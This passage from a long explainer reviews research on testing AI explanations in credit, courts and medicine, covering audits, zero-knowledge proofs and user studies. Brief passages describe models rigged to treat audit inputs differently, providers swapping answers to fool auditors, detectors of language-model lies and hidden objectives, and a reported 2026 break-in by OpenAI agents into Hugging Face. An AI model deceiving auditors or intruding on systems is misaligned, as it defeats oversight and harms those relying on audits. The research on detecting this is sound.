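Günther and colleagues recommend giving readers information about the model's simplicity or stability alongside the explanation. A provider could guarantee a maximum tree depth, a limit on how fast the score can change, or the same decision for everyone in a stated region.

Suppose a refused applicant receives a letter stating that an income of €2,600 would have led to a score of 66, against a cut-off of 60. Without a guarantee, an income of €2,590 might still have led to a refusal. If the provider guarantees that the score changes by at most 1 point for every €50 of income, then every income from €2,300 to €2,900 would also have led to approval, as long as nothing else changed.

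Testers can also try to disprove a guarantee. One pair of applications whose scores differ by more than the guarantee allows is enough to disprove it, but failing to find such a pair doesn't prove it. Anyone who can inspect the model can confirm the depth of a tree. Guaranteeing that a counterfactual is the closest one is much harder, because the usual searches can miss a smaller change that would also alter the decision.

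Von Luxburg, who worked on both studies, is due to speak about the results at a major machine-learning conference in December 2026. The abstract (NeurIPS, 2026) questions the use of post-hoc explanations for complex models in a legal context and refers to the AI Act. Courts may require less than Günther and colleagues' mathematical definition of an informative explanation. A single true counterfactual could fail that definition and still provide the kind of explanation that the Court of Justice suggested in CK's case. The guarantee matters most to an applicant who plans to act on the letter and can't match the suggested figures exactly.

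### When explanations make an audit cheaper

For simple models, explanations can save an auditor a lot of work. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) considers an auditor checking whether a model uses a particular input, such as gender. Without explanations, the auditor can submit random pairs of applications that differ only in gender until a pair gets different decisions. If one pair in 100 does, the auditor needs about 300 pairs for a 95% chance of finding one.

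If the model is a weighted sum with a cut-off, an auditor can tell from one counterfactual explanation whether it uses gender. The smallest change that turns a refusal into an approval alters each input in proportion to its weight, so the gender entry changes if the model gives it weight and stays the same otherwise. This test requires the closest possible counterfactual, from a search that was free to change gender. Software that gives applicants practical advice usually holds gender fixed, so an auditor who relied on its counterfactuals could wrongly clear a discriminatory model.

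Yadav and colleagues also tested decision trees, using the path of conditions behind each decision as the explanation. On credit-default data, their auditor needed an average of 17 questions to discover that a tree of depth 9 used the applicant's sex, compared with 176 for random testing. At depth 15, the averages were 54 and 905, and in the worst case the auditor would have to explore all 1,030 nodes of the tree. Anchors don't reduce the number of questions in the worst case, but typical anchors more than halved it for a weighted-sum model of income data.

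These savings are consistent with Günther and colleagues' results, because the auditor knows in advance that the model has a simple form. They also depend on an honest provider. If the provider answers every question using a model other than the one being audited, the auditor can't detect it. If the decisions are genuine but the explanations may be false, checking the explanations can take more work than it saves. Detecting a 1-percentage-point error in an anchor's stated accuracy takes on the order of 10,000 cases, while on the order of 100 random pairs can reveal an effect that occurs in 1% of pairs. Yadav and colleagues therefore recommend ignoring the explanations when the provider is likely to lie.

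An auditor who can choose the questions may not need the provider's explanations. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained eight models on data from a stroke trial and made three flawed copies of each. One copy underestimated the risk for a subgroup of patients, another reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and the third had an abrupt jump in risk. The language model GPT-6 Astra could submit any patient data but received only the clinical model's predictions. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, and a typical run took 16 minutes. A script written for the purpose found all 24 flaws.

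The language model also raised many minor or false alarms. Of the 1,089 reported problems that Liu and Yang could check, 60% failed their test, mostly because the effect was real but small. They couldn't find 15% of the reported problems in the models at all. GPT-6 Astra listed more problems for the clean models than for the flawed ones, so a buyer can't judge a model by the length of the list. The task was easier than a real audit might be, because the planted flaws were large, the prompt named the three kinds of problem, and nobody had built the models to deceive an auditor.

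This success is consistent with Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's proof, which covers the worst case for an auditor who receives random applications. An auditor who chooses the applications can submit many from any region, however rare such applicants are in real life. But some of these applications will look artificial, and models rigged against LIME and SHAP exploit this by treating artificial applications differently from real ones.

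### What more access adds

A buyer or regulator that can negotiate for more access should decide which questions it needs to answer:

| Access | What a tester can do with it | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Past cases only | Compare each letter with decisions about similar people | Whether letters with very small regions are accurate |
| Chosen questions | Change one input at a time and fill small regions with cases | Whether the answers come from the deployed model, and whether it treats test cases differently |
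| The model's weights | Run the model in private and confirm guarantees such as tree depth | Whether the deployer uses this same model |
| Training data | Build realistic test cases and train comparison models | Whether the data is complete and genuine |

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained about 3,000 small models and then trained other networks to audit them. In estimates of the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups, asking the model more questions reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the auditing network was large enough. Seeing inside the model reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, because the gap depends only on the model's outputs.

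Access mattered much more for catching a company that answered a question with the model's response to a different application. With only yes-or-no answers, the auditing network did no better than chance, regardless of the number of questions. Access to the score raised its average chance of ranking a swapped answer as more suspicious than a genuine one from 50% to about 58%, and access to all the model's internal layers raised it to about 69%. The test was deliberately hard because each swapped answer came from the most similar application with the opposite result and a similar level of confidence. The models had only five inputs, so the figures may not carry over to a real credit model. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, a 2026 paper, also analyzes how providers can manipulate fairness audits that rely on questions alone.

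Sharing scores may be a reasonable compromise for a provider that won't release its model's weights. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) found that scores can substantially reduce the number of questions needed in some fairness audits, but help little when a model is close to the permitted limit. The tester also still has to check the decisions, because a gap in average scores can differ from the gap in approval rates.

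Goyal and colleagues trained networks to recognise lies told by language models. A network with access to one of the model's internal layers and 100 examples did slightly better than one with 3,000 examples and no internal access. But with full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 on the kind of lie in the training examples to 0.67 on new kinds (0.5 is chance). A lender should therefore test such a detector on false self-explanations before relying on it to catch them.

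Goyal and colleagues also cite an earlier exercise in which a team with access to a language model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while a team that could only question the model did not. Because the first team had both, the exercise doesn't show whether the weights or the data made the difference.

Conditions on access can also limit its value. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026, three outside researchers investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, they had to keep to seven agreed questions, couldn't query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI remove non-public information from their report. A contract with a provider should therefore specify which model testers can use, for how long, and what they may publish.

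### Proving where an explanation came from

A provider can prove some things about its model without revealing it. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) combines two cryptographic tools to do this. The provider first publishes a commitment, a string of characters that binds it to one set of weights without disclosing them. For each applicant, it then supplies the decision, a LIME explanation and a zero-knowledge proof, which the applicant's software checks. The proof shows that the provider calculated the explanation correctly from the committed weights but reveals nothing else about them.

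This prevents a provider from using one model for decisions and another for explanations, or from switching models after an audit. It also stops the provider from rerunning LIME until it gets a result it likes. LIME's altered copies of the input depend on two random numbers, one the provider committed to in advance and one the applicant supplies, so neither side can choose the copies.

On a server with 64 processors, a proof for standard LIME on a neural network took at most about 1.5 minutes to generate and 0.12 seconds to check, and was at most about 13 kilobytes. A version that first looks for a nearby case with the opposite decision took almost five minutes. At the faster version's average of 1.17 minutes, a lender with 10,000 applications a day would need 195 hours of proof generation daily, though it could limit the proofs to applicants who ask for them. The networks were very small,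 with two layers of 16 units, and converting their weights for use in the proofs reduced accuracy by about 1%.

A valid proof shows that LIME ran correctly on the committed model, but LIME's scores can still be wrong. A provider can also commit to a model that it trained to produce harmless explanations, and every proof for that model would be valid. Yadav and colleagues point to separate research on proving how a provider trained its model, which might help. The proof doesn't cover an outdated debt in the applicant's file, an employee who overrides the model's score, or the software that turns LIME's scores into a letter.

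A proof about the whole explanation layer would be more useful to some buyers than a proof for each letter. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) describes how a model's owner can support a public statistic by evaluating many generated cases while an auditor checks far fewer. For example, a provider might claim that correcting the main factor in the letter raises the applicant's score in at least 98% of test cases. The auditor should help decide how to generate the cases and what counts as a correct letter, because otherwise the provider could choose easy cases.

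## Do people affected by a decision understand the explanation?

An applicant can misunderstand the reasons in a refusal letter even if the provider can prove that its software calculated them correctly. Asking applicants whether the letter was clear is a poor check, because people often think they have understood an explanation when they haven't. A better test gives applicants tasks with right and wrong answers.

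### Five tasks for one letter

Suppose the toy lender sends its refused applicant this letter:

> We have refused your loan application. It scored 30 points, and we approve applications that score at least 60. Our records show high debt and no stable income. They also show that you have lived at the same address for a long time, which added 10 points. You would have scored 60 with a stable income, or 50 with low debt but no stable income. You can ask one of our employees to review this decision.

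Each participant also gets a card with the true facts about the person they are playing. Some cards match the letter. Others show a permanent job or a debt already repaid, so the lender's record is wrong.

| Task | Question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the refusal | In your own words, why did the lender refuse the loan? | The score was too low, mainly because the records show no stable income. High debt also lowered it, but wasn't the only reason. |
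| Predict another result | Another applicant has low debt but is otherwise the same as you. Will the lender approve the loan? | No. The score would be 50. |
| Say what to change | What one change would have got you the loan? Would it still be enough if you had to move house to make it? | A stable income. No, because moving would take away 10 points and leave a score of 50. |
| Find the error | Does anything in the letter conflict with your card? | Nothing, the income or the debt, depending on the card. |
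| Decide whether to appeal | Will you ask for a review? If so, what will you tell the lender? | If the income is wrong, yes, because the corrected score is 60. If the debt is wrong, the applicant should report it, but the correction alone gives only 50. If nothing is wrong, the letter gives no grounds for an appeal. |

The prediction question only tests careful reading, because its answer is in the letter. The question about moving is harder because the reader has to combine two facts. For the first task, two people should mark the answers against a list written in advance, without knowing which version of the letter each participant read. In the last task, testers shouldn't mark a request for review as a mistake just because the card matches the letter, since anyone may request one. It is more useful to compare how often people request a review when the lender is wrong with how often they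 do so when it is right.

If a letter includes attribution scores, the test should also ask participants what a score means. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (2024) asked participants what a percentage in a medical explanation meant and offered four definitions. The toy lender could ask a similar question about its SHAP score of −40 for income. Many readers would probably think a stable income would have added 40 points, but it would have added 30. If most participants choose the 40-point answer, the lender should replace the score with the two what-if statements in the letter above.

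A participant in *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts want from explanations under the GDPR, argued when discussing SHAP charts that applicants can contest a decision without understanding it. That is true of asking for a review, but an applicant who can't name the mistake depends on the reviewer to find it.

### When a fuller letter makes people worse judges

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published a large experiment of this kind. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, asked 8,860 UK adults to imagine that they had applied for a credit card. Each person saw five profiles with the lender's letters and accepted or challenged each decision. One approval and one refusal were correct, and three refusals were wrong:

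- The lender's data included a debt collection account that the applicant had never had.
- The algorithm considered only debt collection accounts and ignored an income of £180,000.
- The algorithm considered several factors but ignored an income of £280,000.

Belton and colleagues randomly assigned each participant one of four kinds of letter. The first kind listed all the data available about the applicant, next to the average for past applicants, without indicating what had mattered. The most detailed kind listed only the factors the algorithm had used, with their importance, their effect and the exact decision rule. The results for these two were:

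| | All the data, no reasons | Factors used, with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the correct refusal | 94% | 93% |
| Challenged the refusal based on wrong data | 92% | 93% |
| Challenged the refusal based on one factor | 77% | 59% |
| Challenged the refusal that ignored several factors, including income | 51% | 31% |
| Knew which factor mattered most | 67% | 85% |
| Felt confident about disagreeing with a wrong decision | 72% | 76% |
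| Thought they had enough information | 62% | 78% |

People given the detailed letter learned more about the algorithm and felt more confident, but they were much worse at noticing that the algorithm had made a bad decision. Anyone choosing between the letters based only on a satisfaction survey or a test of the explanation's contents would have chosen the wrong one.

Belton and colleagues suggest that when people see a rule, they check whether the lender followed it and stop asking whether it is sensible. Part of the experiment supports this. Adding the rule to an otherwise identical letter cut successful challenges by 12 percentage points in the one-factor case and 5 points in the other. The first kind of letter probably had another advantage, because it showed the applicant's £280,000 income next to an average of £43,166. The other letters left income out because the algorithm hadn't used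 it.

People who saw only the factors used, without the rule, were slightly better at spotting the wrong data than people who saw the complete list, by about 2 points. The complete list had just six entries, so the difference could be larger with a real credit file.

With the first kind of letter, 86% of people correctly answered a question about whether a factor helped or hurt an application, although the letter didn't include this information. They must have relied on common sense, so a high score on this question is weak evidence that an explanation works. (The main report describes a question about debt collection accounts, while the FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) gives one about income, but people could use common sense to answer either.) Testers should therefore always include a group that gets no reasons, and ask some questions to which the obvious answer is wrong.

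Only 46% of the same group chose the right description of the algorithm's role, which was to compare applicants with similar people and flag risky applicants for an employee to review. But one wrong option differed only in leaving out the comparison, so some people who chose it may have understood the more important point, that an employee reviews the case. Each wrong option in a test should represent a misunderstanding that would matter to the applicant.

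The correct refusal was also very easy to accept, because the applicant had four recent debt collection accounts and was using 96% of the available credit. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether any of the letters led people to challenge reasonable refusals. Testing that would require some correct refusals close to the approval line.

### Empty explanations

A placebo explanation looks like a reason but gives the reader no new information. For the toy lender, it might read: "We assessed your income, debt and address history, and together these did not meet our requirements." Giving this letter to one group of participants and the real letter to another is a simple way to check what a survey measures. If both letters are rated equally highly, the ratings aren't evidence that the real letter informs anyone.

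In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) asked 189 Americans to choose the best age for imaginary people to start claiming Social Security, the US state pension. Participants practised on ten cases with real explanations, placebo explanations or none, then did ten more without help. For someone who should wait until 70, the placebo began "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run". The real explanation was that people who expect to live long should claim later because this increases their monthly payments.

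In the test, people who had practised with real explanations were wrong by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 years for the placebo group and 2.87 for the group given no explanations. Real explanations were clearly better than placebos. They were also clearly better than no explanations when measured by the bonuses participants earned for accuracy, but not by average error. Yet satisfaction with the AI assistant differed by no more than half a point on a seven-point scale between people given real explanations and those given placebos.

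Shymanski and colleagues got a less clear result when they asked people how much the explanations had helped. They could show neither that the ratings differed nor that they were the same. People who did better in the test gave higher ratings, so the ratings may partly reflect how well people thought they had done.

Placebo explanations don't always have the same effect as real ones. In earlier research that Shymanski and colleagues review, empty reasons raised trust in a healthy-eating recommender as much as real ones did, but meaningless and meaningful highlighting on images led to different levels of confidence. A 1978 study found that people accept empty excuses more readily when little is at stake. A refused applicant has more at stake than a volunteer practising on made-up pension cases, and so may read the explanation more critically. This is a good reason to run the placebo test on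 the actual letter.

Self-reported understanding has similar problems. Another study in the same review found that people rated their own understanding lower after taking a test. A tester can measure this change by asking people to rate their understanding before and after the tasks.

Ratings of satisfaction and of understanding can also favour different explanations. Alam and Mueller (2021), in *Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust*, had 80 students play patients whose AI doctor first gave the wrong diagnosis. Giving students reasons for each decision made them more satisfied when the diagnosis changed. A tutorial on how the system worked didn't make them more satisfied at that point, but students who saw it later reported understanding the system better than students who got no explanation. A provider that could choose which rating to report after seeing the results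 could make either explanation look better.

### Scores or a story?

Lay readers seem to prefer prose to charts of SHAP scores. Martens and colleagues tested this in 2025 with explanations that a language model had turned into short stories. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that general readers in that study found the stories more convincing than SHAP output alone in 93% of cases, and more convincing than bare counterfactuals in 90%. Their understanding of the model, measured objectively, also tended to improve greatly with the SHAP stories. This is good evidence for prose because the study tested what readers understood.

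In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people explanation charts from seven scenarios, with and without text written by a language model. The text raised self-reported understanding by 0.35 points and self-reported trust by 0.26 points on five-point scales. The study did not test whether participants had understood the charts correctly, and a placebo might have produced some of the same gain.

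*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) included a placebo, but its readers were language models standing in for people. The models had to judge how far off an electricity forecast was. They were right 41.7% of the time with SHAP scores and performance figures, and 39.2% with a well-written narrative added, which is no real difference. Across the experiments, narratives made the models more confident, and the placebo comparison suggested that the presence of text caused this, rather than its content. Narratives also made the models worse at flagging unreliable forecasts when the input data was abnormal. Language models may not react as a refused applicant would, so these results are mainly a reason to run the same comparison on people.

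Prose is more persuasive than charts, which is dangerous when the prose is wrong, as it often was with the small language models that Van den Bulck and colleagues tested. A lender comparing the two should therefore plant errors in both. If the toy lender wrote in its letter that a long stay at one address had lowered the score, only readers who also had the table of points could notice the contradiction, and the test would measure how many did.

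### When an explanation discourages appeals

Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine receiving an unfavourable court decision made with the help of AI. One group read how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation, and the third group got no explanation. The results appeared in a ResponseSource press release, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, on 10 November 2026.

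On seven-point scales, confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one, and emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. The average intention to appeal was 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 for people who read how the AI worked, and 4.33 for those who read how it had reached its recommendation.

Whether this is good news for courts, as the press release presents it, depends on whether the rulings are right. An explanation that persuades the loser not to appeal saves everyone time and money if the ruling is right, but leaves the mistake in place if it is wrong. The press release doesn't separate right rulings from wrong ones, and it reports no test of whether participants understood the explanations.

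It reports that a feeling of being respected accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust. Respect has value in itself, and *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (2025) examines theories of fair procedure based on rights and relationships as well as on good outcomes. But people can feel respected without learning anything that would help them judge the ruling. A polite but uninformative explanation might therefore reduce appeals almost as much as an informative one.

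A tester can separate the two possibilities by giving half the participants a wrong decision. Suppose the rates of appeal are as follows:

| Letter | Appeal a wrong decision | Appeal a correct decision | All appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Informative explanation | 70% | 20% | 45% |
| Soothing explanation | 40% | 40% | 40% |

The soothing explanation reduces appeals the most, but it doesn't help anyone tell a wrong decision from a correct one. The relevant measure is the gap between the first two columns, which is 50 percentage points for the informative explanation and zero for the others.

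In the FCA experiment, averaged across three wrong refusals, nearly three-quarters of people challenged the decision when shown the plain list of data, compared with about three-fifths when shown the rule. Acceptance of the correct refusal hardly changed. More trust and fewer appeals should therefore count as a warning until the provider shows that people still appeal against wrong decisions.

What people say they would do in an imaginary case may also differ from what they do after losing a real one. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of UK evidence, found no study of the effects on people whose own legal matter had gone through an AI-assisted process. Outcomes strongly influence ratings, too. Pfeuffer, a psychologist in Germany, ran an experiment with 929 people and found that getting a favourable result was the strongest single predictor of whether they thought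 an AI system was fair. If a lender averages satisfaction across approved and refused applicants, the result will mostly reflect the share it approved.

### Whom to recruit

The test should use people who might receive the letter. For a lender, this means recently refused applicants and people with similar finances, including some with thin credit files or irregular incomes. It should also include people who struggle with numbers, people reading in a second language, and people with disabilities that affect reading. Belton and colleagues broke down their results only by age and sex, so their averages don't show how well the letters worked for these groups.

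Language may affect how well people understand an explanation. In *ContextualSHAP* (2025), laypeople found SHAP charts easier to understand with text tailored to the context, and some particularly valued having it in their native language. These were ratings, not test scores, so a lender that translates its letters should give the same tasks in each language and compare the scores. Someone who uses a screen reader should take the test with one, because the software reads a table aloud cell by cell. Someone with low numeracy may understand "a stable income would have been enough" but not a list of points. The lender can check this by testing both versions.

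Online workers are convenient to test, but their results tend to overstate how well real applicants would understand an explanation. Shymanski and colleagues accepted only people with an approval rate of at least 98% on previous platform work, and used attention checks. Belton and colleagues paid for each right answer, and only 1.6% of their participants dropped out. A refused applicant may be upset, read the letter on a phone, or give up halfway. Online workers also had the facts in front of them, whereas an applicant may not remember the date of an old debt. However, real applicants have the advantage of knowing things about their own lives that no card would include.

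The provider's staff are worse test participants because they already know what the letter is supposed to mean. Experts in the *ContextualSHAP* study could interpret the charts directly and gained little from the tailored text, which helped laypeople most. Truss and colleagues also found the largest gains among people with the least experience of AI explanations. Testing on staff could therefore lead a provider to drop sentences that applicants need.

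A sensible compromise is to use online workers to eliminate bad drafts and confusing questions, then run the final test with people who have had a real refusal. The lender could find them through its own records, with their consent, or through debt-advice charities, and should offer paper and telephone versions for people who don't use online panels. The lender must also tell participants that the test letter isn't a new decision about them.

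## Do explanations help decision-makers catch the AI's mistakes?

A loan officer or doctor usually reads the explanation before the decision is made and can still overrule the AI, unlike a refused applicant, who reads it afterward. An explanation is useful to them if it leads them to reject the AI's output when it is wrong and accept it when it is right. In experiments, explanations have raised people's confidence and their agreement with the AI more reliably than their ability to spot its mistakes.

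### What to measure

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats overreliance as a behavior rather than a feeling, so a survey about trust can't measure it. A tester needs three figures from people's decisions: how often they accept the AI's correct outputs, how often they accept its wrong ones, and how often the person and the AI together reach the right decision (joint accuracy).

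Suppose a loan officer reviews 100 applications, and the AI's recommendation to approve or refuse is right for 80 of them and wrong for 20. With invented results, the three figures might look like this:

| | AI's recommendation alone | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 72 of 80 (90%) | 78 of 80 (97.5%) |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 10 of 20 (50%) | 15 of 20 (75%) |
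| Joint accuracy | 82% | 83% |

With the explanation, the officer makes one more right decision but catches only 5 of the 20 mistakes instead of 10. A provider that published only the joint accuracy could present this as an improvement. For yes-or-no decisions, the relationship is:

Joint accuracy = p × R + (1 − p) × (1 − W)

Here p is the share of the AI's outputs that are right, R is the share of right outputs that people accept, and W is the share of wrong outputs that they accept. When p is high, a small rise in R can hide a large rise in W. The formula doesn't directly apply to medical diagnosis, because a doctor who rejects one wrong diagnosis may replace it with another wrong one.

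Acceptance also overstates the AI's influence, since the officer might have reached the same decision alone. Ibrahim and colleagues describe two measures that deal with this by recording the person's own answer before showing the AI's. The switch fraction is how often people then change their answer to the AI's. The weight of advice does the same job for numbers:

Weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (AI's answer − first answer)

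If a doctor first chooses 10 units of insulin, sees that the AI recommends 14 and settles on 13, the doctor has moved 3 of the 4 units towards the AI's recommendation, so the weight of advice is 0.75. Asking for a first answer may change how people use the AI, so measures that require one best suit workplaces that will also ask for one.

### Four groups and enough wrong outputs

A tester should randomly assign people to four groups and give them all the same cases:

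| Group | What the group is for |
|---|---|
| No AI | Measures how well people decide unaided |
| AI's output alone | Shows whether the output helps, compared with no AI |
| AI's output with the real explanation | Shows what the explanation adds to the output |
| AI's output with a deliberately faulty explanation | Shows whether people respond to the content of the explanation |

Without the second group, a provider could credit the explanation with an improvement that came from the AI's output. Without the fourth, nobody can tell whether people used the reasons or were reassured by being given them.

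The faulty explanations should resemble the explanation layer's own failures, such as leaving out the main factor or presenting a point in the applicant's favour as a reason for refusal. Nonsense would be too easy to spot. The tester should attach faulty explanations to both correct and incorrect outputs. Otherwise, people could learn to treat a strange explanation as a sign of an incorrect output.

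The cases must also include enough wrong outputs. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports better accuracy with explanations, but the AI's advice in that study was always correct. In such a test, anything that persuades people to agree with the AI will seem to help. The loan officer in the invented example would have appeared to improve from 90% to 97.5%.

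A test may need hundreds of judgements of wrong outputs to show whether an explanation helps. If people accept 50% of the AI's wrong outputs without an explanation and 40% with one, the tester needs about 385 such judgements in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If each person judges four wrong outputs, each group needs at least 97 people. The real number is higher because some people accept nearly everything and others are suspicious throughout, so four answers from one person provide less information than four from different people.

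If the AI is wrong in only one case in 20, a random sample would need 7,700 judgements per group to include 385 wrong outputs. Testers therefore usually have to add extra cases in which the AI is wrong. These should be mistakes the AI actually made, since randomly reversed recommendations may be easier to notice. But people who notice that the AI is often wrong are likely to become more careful than they would be at work, so the test will probably understate overreliance. A tester can check this with a second, longer session in which the AI makes only one or two mistakes, both late in the session.

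### When people can't check the answer

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati studied people who knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem themselves. Five groups of 25 high-school graduates judged a language model's answers to eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. Four of the eight answers were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

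One group saw only the answer. Another also saw the model's full written reasoning, and a third saw a summary of that reasoning. The other two groups saw explanations that a different model had written afterwards. One of these groups saw arguments only for the answer, and the other saw arguments for and against it.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
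| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

People were equally accurate with the full reasoning and with the two-sided arguments, but for different reasons. Compared with people who saw only the AI's answer, those who saw the full reasoning accepted more right answers and about as many wrong ones, while those who saw both sides accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

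Some studies publish accuracy and recall, which here means the share of right answers accepted, but not the share of wrong answers accepted. When half the answers are wrong, a reader can work it out:

W = 1 + recall − 2 × accuracy

Palod and colleagues separately report recall of 60.9% for the answer-only group, so W is 1 + 0.609 − 2 × 0.538, or about 53%. The same calculation gives 58% for the one-sided arguments and 47% for the two-sided ones. These results differ slightly from the directly reported figures because the paper's tables don't match exactly.

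The paper's headline measure is instead the false-trust ratio, the share of accepted answers that were wrong. The answer-only group did worst, at 47.3%, compared with 43.9% for one-sided arguments and 40.9% for two-sided ones. This contradicts the paper's statement that one-sided explanations and reasoning increased false trust compared with no explanation. The ratio was lower for one-sided arguments because people accepted many more right answers, although they also accepted slightly more wrong ones. The share of wrong answers that people accepted is a better measure of how many mistakes get through.

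The groups were also too small to show whether two-sided arguments changed how people judged wrong answers. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, and even if the arguments had no effect, a gap as large as the one between 54% and 47% would appear about 30% of the time. The share of right answers accepted rose from 60% to about 75%, which is harder to attribute to chance.

Participants' opinions of the explanations were a poor guide to their value. They rated the one-sided arguments most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, although another model had written those arguments afterwards. When participants found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly, perhaps because they sometimes recognized a bad answer by its bad reasoning.

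*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* reports a larger experiment, in which 320 people predicted whether someone earned above a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. They saw a table of facts and GPT-4o's prediction, which was right about 70% of the time. Three-quarters also saw an explanation in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Each person made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether it was right.

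The explanations had no detectable effect on accuracy (p = 0.44). People followed the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with none, and there was weaker evidence of the same effect for mildly persuasive ones. An unplanned analysis found that people followed more wrong predictions as well as more right ones, which would explain why accuracy didn't improve. The most persuasive explanations didn't increase agreement further, and people took longer to decide after reading them. The measured times exclude the time the text took to appear, so the full delay was longer.

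### Experiments with doctors

Doctors may not use explanations any better than these volunteers did, even though they know more about their cases. Early evidence comes from a randomised trial published in the medical journal JAMA in 2023. Clinicians diagnosed hospital patients with help from AI models, some of which the researchers had deliberately biased. The biased models made the clinicians less accurate, and explanations that highlighted parts of the patient's X-ray did not significantly reduce the harm.

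*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) came closest to the four-group design, although the same eight clinicians worked under every condition. The clinicians chose insulin doses for 40 hospital cases, first without AI, then with a recommended dose, and then with the dose and a list of reasons. At least a week separated the rounds. A panel of three specialists supplied the reference doses.

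| | No AI | Recommended dose | Dose with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, in units of insulin | 1.14 | 1.01 | 0.89 |
| Confidence, out of 10 | 7.18 | 7.79 | 8.49 |

The improvement from 1.14 to 0.89 was statistically significant, but the part from adding reasons was not. The rounds always came in the same order, so practice may also have contributed to the improvement. Confidence rose significantly even with the recommended dose alone, although accuracy did not.

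For ten cases, He and colleagues replaced the AI's reasons with faulty ones without telling the clinicians. They shuffled which factor went with which effect on the dose, and experts checked that none of the results described a plausible rare case. The AI's benefit shrank and in some cases reversed, most of all for the four junior clinicians.

The decline is evidence that the clinicians read the reasons, since faulty reasons would have worked equally well if their only effect were to reassure. But the benefit score combined accuracy with confidence, so some of the decline may have been justified doubt about odd reasons rather than worse doses. The shuffling also left the recommended dose unchanged, so the experiment shows that bad reasons can make useful advice less beneficial, but not whether good reasons help a doctor notice a bad dose.

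Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, looked at both right and wrong advice. They gave 20 cases with scans to 101 US radiologists, who wrote their diagnoses in their own words. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood with a short justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

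| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Followed a right diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the explanation was right. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant, and Spitzer and colleagues conclude that such reasoning helps doctors catch and correct the AI's errors. Their figures support this only when the reasoning is compared with the ranked list. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw a single diagnosis. They did better mainly because they followed more of the right diagnoses, and because GPT-4 was right more often when it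 wrote out its reasoning.

Spitzer and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of the explanation format from GPT-4's accuracy by looking only at cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format. In those cases, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning disappeared. They argue that this analysis leaves out the cases where AI support mattered most, and a statistical model that adjusted for GPT-4's correctness still favoured step-by-step reasoning. The format may well matter, but a cleaner test would use the same right and wrong diagnoses for every format and vary only the explanation.

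The poor result for the ranked list is surprising, because doctors learn to consider several diagnoses so that they don't settle on one too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of possibilities that aren't on it.

Two skin cancer studies with overlapping research teams appear to have conflicting results on diagnostic accuracy. In both, dermatologists judged whether magnified images showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. They first saw only the AI's diagnosis, and later also saw an explanation that named visual features and marked them on the image.

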